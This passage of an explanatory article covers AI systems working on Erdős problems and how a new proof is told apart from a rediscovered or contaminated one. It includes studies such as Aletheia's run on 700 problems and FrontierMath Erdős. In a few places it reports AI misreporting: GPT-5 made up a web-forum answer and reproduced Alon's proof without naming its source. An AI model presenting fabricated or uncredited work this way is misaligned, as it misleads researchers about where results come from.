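Nikita Zhivotovskiy of the University of California, Berkeley, gives a detailed example in the paper by Bubeck and colleagues. He and his co-authors had proved a theorem, with uses in statistics, about covering a convex set with a small number of chosen points. When he asked GPT-5 for similar results, it named a paper from 2000 on decisions with several competing goals. The suggestion looked so unrelated that it could have been mistaken for a fabrication, but the paper's proof contained a close counterpart of the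 theorem. The connection led him and his co-authors to extend their result to more precise coverings and to improve on a bound from the older field when the set is convex.

Tao has also described literature search as one of several contributors to a solution. He credited the quick solution of problem #1026 to the combination of people, papers and tools that came together within 48 hours, and thought that one or two mathematicians with simpler tools might have needed weeks or months.

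Finding a published solution is therefore a real contribution to research because it makes the solution available to people who need it, but the credit for solving the problem belongs to the earlier author. Few people needed the solutions to most of the ten Erdős problems, but the same kind of search can matter much more to a mathematician stuck in the middle of a proof.

Literature search has also become more important as AI has become better at proving things. Kevin Barreto, then an undergraduate using GPT-5.2 on Erdős problems, announced a proof of #333. Another user then pointed out Erdős's 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine reports that Barreto asked everyone on the site to put "greater focus on literature search" and said this was the second time it had happened to him. Epoch AI, the research group behind the FrontierMath Erdős test, warns that it is often unclear how much of an announced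 AI solution was already in the literature, and that testing models under controlled conditions does not remove the problem.

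## How a new proof is told apart from a rediscovered one

AI systems have produced both old proofs without credit and arguments that nobody had written down before, and the two can look alike. A proof is a rediscovery if the same statement was already proved in print, whether or not the author of the later proof knew that, and it counts as new if nobody has found an earlier published proof. One old paper is enough to show that a proof is a rediscovery, but a claim that a proof is new depends on a search that found nothing, so a later search can always overturn it.

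The question is harder when there is contamination, meaning that a solution, or most of one, is in the model's training text or in material the model can look up. Adamczewski and Bloom treat contamination as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the model reproduces a whole solution from its training text. Towards the other, it combines known results and techniques in a way that can amount to genuine research.

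### An old proof repeated without its source

GPT-5 made up a web-forum answer about error-correcting codes for Guruswami and Gopalan, but later gave them a correct proof on the same question. They asked how few parity checks can exclude every clique from a collection of graphs on n labelled points. Each check requires a graph to have an even number of links from a fixed list, and the collection contains the graphs that pass every check. A clique here is a graph in which two or more points are all linked to one another and there are no other links.

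A random choice of about n checks works. GPT-5 at first gave a series of faulty arguments that no smaller number would work. When Guruswami and Gopalan challenged these, GPT-5 proved that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary.

The proof turns the checks into equations. Let xᵢ be 1 if point i belongs to the clique and 0 if it doesn't. The number of listed links inside the clique is a sum of products xᵢxⱼ, and the clique passes the check if that sum is even. This gives one quadratic equation for each of the r checks. Another equation, of degree 1, requires the number of points in the clique to be even, which rules out single points. The degrees add up to 2r + 1. Setting every xᵢ to 0 solves all the equations, and the Chevalley–Warning theorem guarantees another solution if 2r + 1 is less than n, so in that case some clique passes every check.

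Guruswami and Gopalan then found, without GPT-5, a construction that needs only this many checks. According to their account, which Bubeck and colleagues print, Noga Alon of Princeton University had posted the same exact answer nearly three years earlier, and GPT-5's part of the proof was identical to his. Guruswami and Gopalan concluded that GPT-5 had reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source.

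That is the most likely explanation, although Chevalley–Warning is a standard tool and two people could find the same short argument independently. After learning of Alon's paper, the researchers described the problem to GPT-5 Pro in a new conversation and asked what it knew about it. This time it named the paper. A user who asks a model only for a proof, and not for the relevant literature, may never learn of the source.

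### Proofs later found in print

Barreto's Christmas announcement about #333 failed for a simpler reason. He and a friend, Liam Price, had been giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. The model made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof of #333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He and Price believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself before any human. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős's 1977 paper was found a few hours later.

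The claim that the proof was new would have failed even if GPT-5.2 had never been exposed to the 1977 paper, because a proof is new only if it has not already been published. Whether the model had been exposed to the published proof is a separate question, known as contamination.

The history of #397 is less clear. A Google system found a counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro later found the same one with Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing Lean proofs. Somebody then noticed that the problem was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Competition questions and their answers are widely available online, so both models' training data may well have included this one.

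### A new theorem by known methods

By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had obtained a solution to #728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. The problem is to determine how large a + b − n can be when a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The original statement allowed easy answers with very large a and b, so the solution adds a condition that excludes them. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, calls #728 the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system".

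The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so a + b − n = k, and shows that k can be roughly any chosen multiple of log n. The binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) must divide C(2m, m), and the proof checks this one prime at a time. By Kummer's theorem, the exponent of a prime p in the factorization of C(2m, m) is the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. For example, 5 is 101 in binary. Adding it to itself takes two carries, so C(10, 5) = 252 is divisible by 2² but not by 2³.

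Large primes are easy to handle. For small primes, a counting argument shows that some m gives many carries in every such base at once, and that none of m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime.

Carl Pomerance had already proved that for any fixed k, the number n + k divides C(2n, n) for almost every n. He used Kummer's theorem and the idea that digits behave as if they were random. The AI proof lets k grow with n and deals with a more complicated divisor. After the AI proof appeared, Pomerance wrote a note extending the earlier work to similar results. Barreto stresses that the AI argument closely follows earlier human ones.

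The solution to #728 is a new proof because the theorem had not been published. But Pomerance soon reached similar results with methods he already had, which suggests that the problem had stayed open mainly because nobody who knew those methods had tried it.

### A new result by people and GPT-5

The project in which Sawhney and Sellke located ten published solutions also led to a new one, for #848. The problem concerns sets A of numbers up to N such that ab + 1 is never square-free for a and b in A, including a = b. The numbers that leave remainder 7 on division by 25 form such a set, since 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is divisible by 25. They make up 4% of all numbers, and Erdős asked whether any such set can be larger.

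On Bloom's site, van Doorn had made partial progress by considering only the case a = b, which limits A to about 10.5% of all numbers. Sawhney then gave GPT-5 Pro a prompt based on another visitor's comment. The model suggested using one unexpected member of A to restrict all the others.

Suppose A contains a number b whose remainder on division by 25 is neither 7 nor 18. If a has remainder 7 or 18, then 25 does not divide ab + 1, so the square of some other prime must, which happens for relatively few a. The limit falls to about 5.5%. If b is also even, then ab + 1 is odd, so 4 cannot divide it, and the limit falls to about 3.8%. That is below 4%, so a set as large as Erdős's cannot contain such an even b.

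GPT-5 made many errors when it tried to take this further, and Sawhney and Sellke did the remaining casework. They describe its contribution as a key step "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". Credit is unusually easy to divide here because the comments on Bloom's site and the transcript of the conversation are both public.

### A new result by an AI system

The unit distance conjecture, #90, is the clearest case of a new result from AI. Erdős used square grids to show that n points in the plane can have n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs at distance 1, where c is a positive constant. The extra part of the exponent, c/log log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that the same is true for the largest possible number of pairs. OpenAI's model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε)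 such pairs.

The points of a square grid correspond to the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these with the integers of larger and larger number fields, which are number systems made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. The integers of such a field form a lattice in a space with many complex coordinates. The construction supplies many steps between lattice points that have length exactly 1 in every coordinate. When the lattice points in a bounded region are projected onto a single coordinate, each step joins pairs of points in the plane that are one unit apart. As the number of coordinates grows, the numbers of points and steps both grow exponentially, which keeps the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

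Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* and got an ε of about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. Devlin reports in *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem* that Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote that paper, later raised ε to 0.014.

Alon and colleagues trace most of the ingredients to earlier work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, by Golod and Shafarevich, and by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, and note that coding theorists had long used similar sequences of number fields. Using ever larger fields on this problem was new. Most experts had probably believed the conjecture was true.

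The evidence for novelty is much stronger here than for #728. Specialists had worked on the problem for decades, and nine mathematicians who looked for the argument's sources found earlier ideas but no earlier disproof. The model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the write-up. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended a human paper with this proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation".

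### What Google's system found in 700 problems

Single cases can't show how common each outcome is. The best figures come from Feng and colleagues. From 2 to 9 December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system built on Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems listed as open. Aletheia checked its own answers in ordinary language and put forward 212 as potentially correct.

Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these, and found 137 wrong and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. That left 13 correct answers to the questions he meant to ask, covering less than 2% of the 700 problems.

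| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Apparently new solution | #652, #1051 |
| Apparently new solution to one part | #654, #935, #1040 |
| Aletheia's own solution, later found in print | #397, #659, #1089 |
| Published solution located by Aletheia | #333, #591, #705, #992, #1105 |

The first version of the paper therefore lists five results as apparently new and eight as already in print. Quanta Magazine later gave the figures as four and nine, and Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, also counts four new solutions. Feng and colleagues had warned that their classification was "at best, an upper bound on novelty". Their own count of new solutions fell from nine to five as they and outside experts searched the literature, which took longer than checking the proofs.

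The experts on the team judged that none of the five deserved its own research paper, and #652 followed immediately from published results. Feng and colleagues attribute the open labels to obscurity. They find it highly plausible that people found even the apparently new solutions years ago but didn't think them important enough to publish.

The Aletheia researchers also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training without credit. For #397, #659 and #1089, they read the record of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not taken the solution directly from the earlier source. Such a record cannot rule out that the model absorbed the solution, or an account of it, during training. This is probably how GPT-5 came to copy Alon's proof.

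### Why a Lean proof does not settle novelty

Lean checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not whether the result is already in the literature. ChatGPT's Lean proof of Hall's 1947 counterexample to Erdős problem #707 passed the same check that a proof of a new theorem would have to pass.

Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question Erdős meant. Problem #741, for example, uses the word "density", which has several meanings. Another Google system disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version is still open. Jiang and colleagues therefore want separate evidence that the formal statement matches the problem, that the proof is correct and that the result is original. A Lean proof does help indirectly with checking originality, since experts who don't have to check each step can spend their time searching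 the literature.

Expert searches, public scrutiny and time help people identify rediscoveries. Outside experts helped reduce the count in Google's study, and a public post led to #333 being recognized as a rediscovery within hours. Guruswami and Gopalan already had an exact answer when they learned of Alon's paper.

The references a model supplies are no substitute for a literature search. In October 2026 the referees of First Proof (2026) judged the citations adequate in only four of ten solutions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and in seven by ProofCouncil, a system that organises repeated work by the same model.

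Failing to find an earlier solution is stronger evidence that a proof is new when the problem is famous, because specialists would almost certainly have noticed a published solution. A solution to an obscure problem may be an aside in a paper that nobody connects with Erdős. Solutions to the easy, neglected problems that AI solved first are therefore the hardest to confirm as new.

Unpublished work is harder still to trace, and a literature search cannot settle a dispute over whether a proof drew on it. OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances in August 2026, and Liu reports that researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

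### Tao's caveats about counting

In January 2026 Tao said that among the Erdős problems solved so far, the more of the work AI had done, the easier or less novel the solution tended to be. The solutions ranged from short ones by AI alone, which mostly followed a standard technique and often had a very similar result already in the literature, to difficult papers by people who had used AI only for secondary tasks such as code, references or pictures. The unit distance proof, four months later, was an exception to this pattern.

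Tao's objections to counting announced solutions still apply. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's summary of his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, people often don't report their failures, how many attempts they made, what the attempts cost or how much a mathematician guided the model.

Even the number of problems solved can be ambiguous. In May 2026 a second DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine were formal statements drawn from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

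### How OpenAI's announcements changed

The October 2025 posts gave problem numbers but no arguments or references, so readers had to take the word "found" on trust. Readers could check the proof of the unit distance result, and the companion paper explained which ideas were old and how the model had produced the argument. Bloom, who had rebutted the October claim, was one of the paper's nine authors.

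That much care is hard to repeat on a large scale. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 groups of results. Within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen, Liu reports. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company took advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study and set up procedures for revisions and citations. OpenAI also published Lean versions of many of the proofs and disclosed that it had attempted about 4,000 problems, which answers one of Tao's objections.

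### Bloom's later judgement and the position in December 2026

Bloom had long criticised the use of the whole list as a measure of AI progress, because the problems differ so much in difficulty and importance. In the September 2026 paper with Adamczewski, Bloom made an exception for the AI solutions of #90, #146 and #183. These problems were famous in their fields and had already been the subject of numerous papers and partial results. Bloom called their solution "a watershed moment" for AI's ability to do meaningful mathematical research. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August.

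Bloom and Adamczewski built FrontierMath Erdős, a test of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, in a single attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Because the problems were open, a model could not recall a published solution. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a solution might still be a small change to existing methods.

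GPT-6 Astra scored 3% in the first round, disproving #74 and proving #126. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, scored 0%. The Lean requirement probably lowers the scores. OpenAI's unit distance proof was 18 pages, but Epoch AI reports that the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

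In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra also settled #1, #548 and #571. Problem #1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest still open. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be a smaller fraction of 2ⁿ than any fixed in advance.

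As of 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's results page listed solutions to 17 of the 68 problems. The total includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it is not a score for any model, but OpenAI's October release alone solved many of the 17.

AI's results on famous problems now go well beyond Erdős's. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to disprove, in three or more dimensions, the Jacobian conjecture about when a polynomial map can be reversed. Liu reports that on 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the central conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it while working with Claude and released it in Lean with a short explanatory note.
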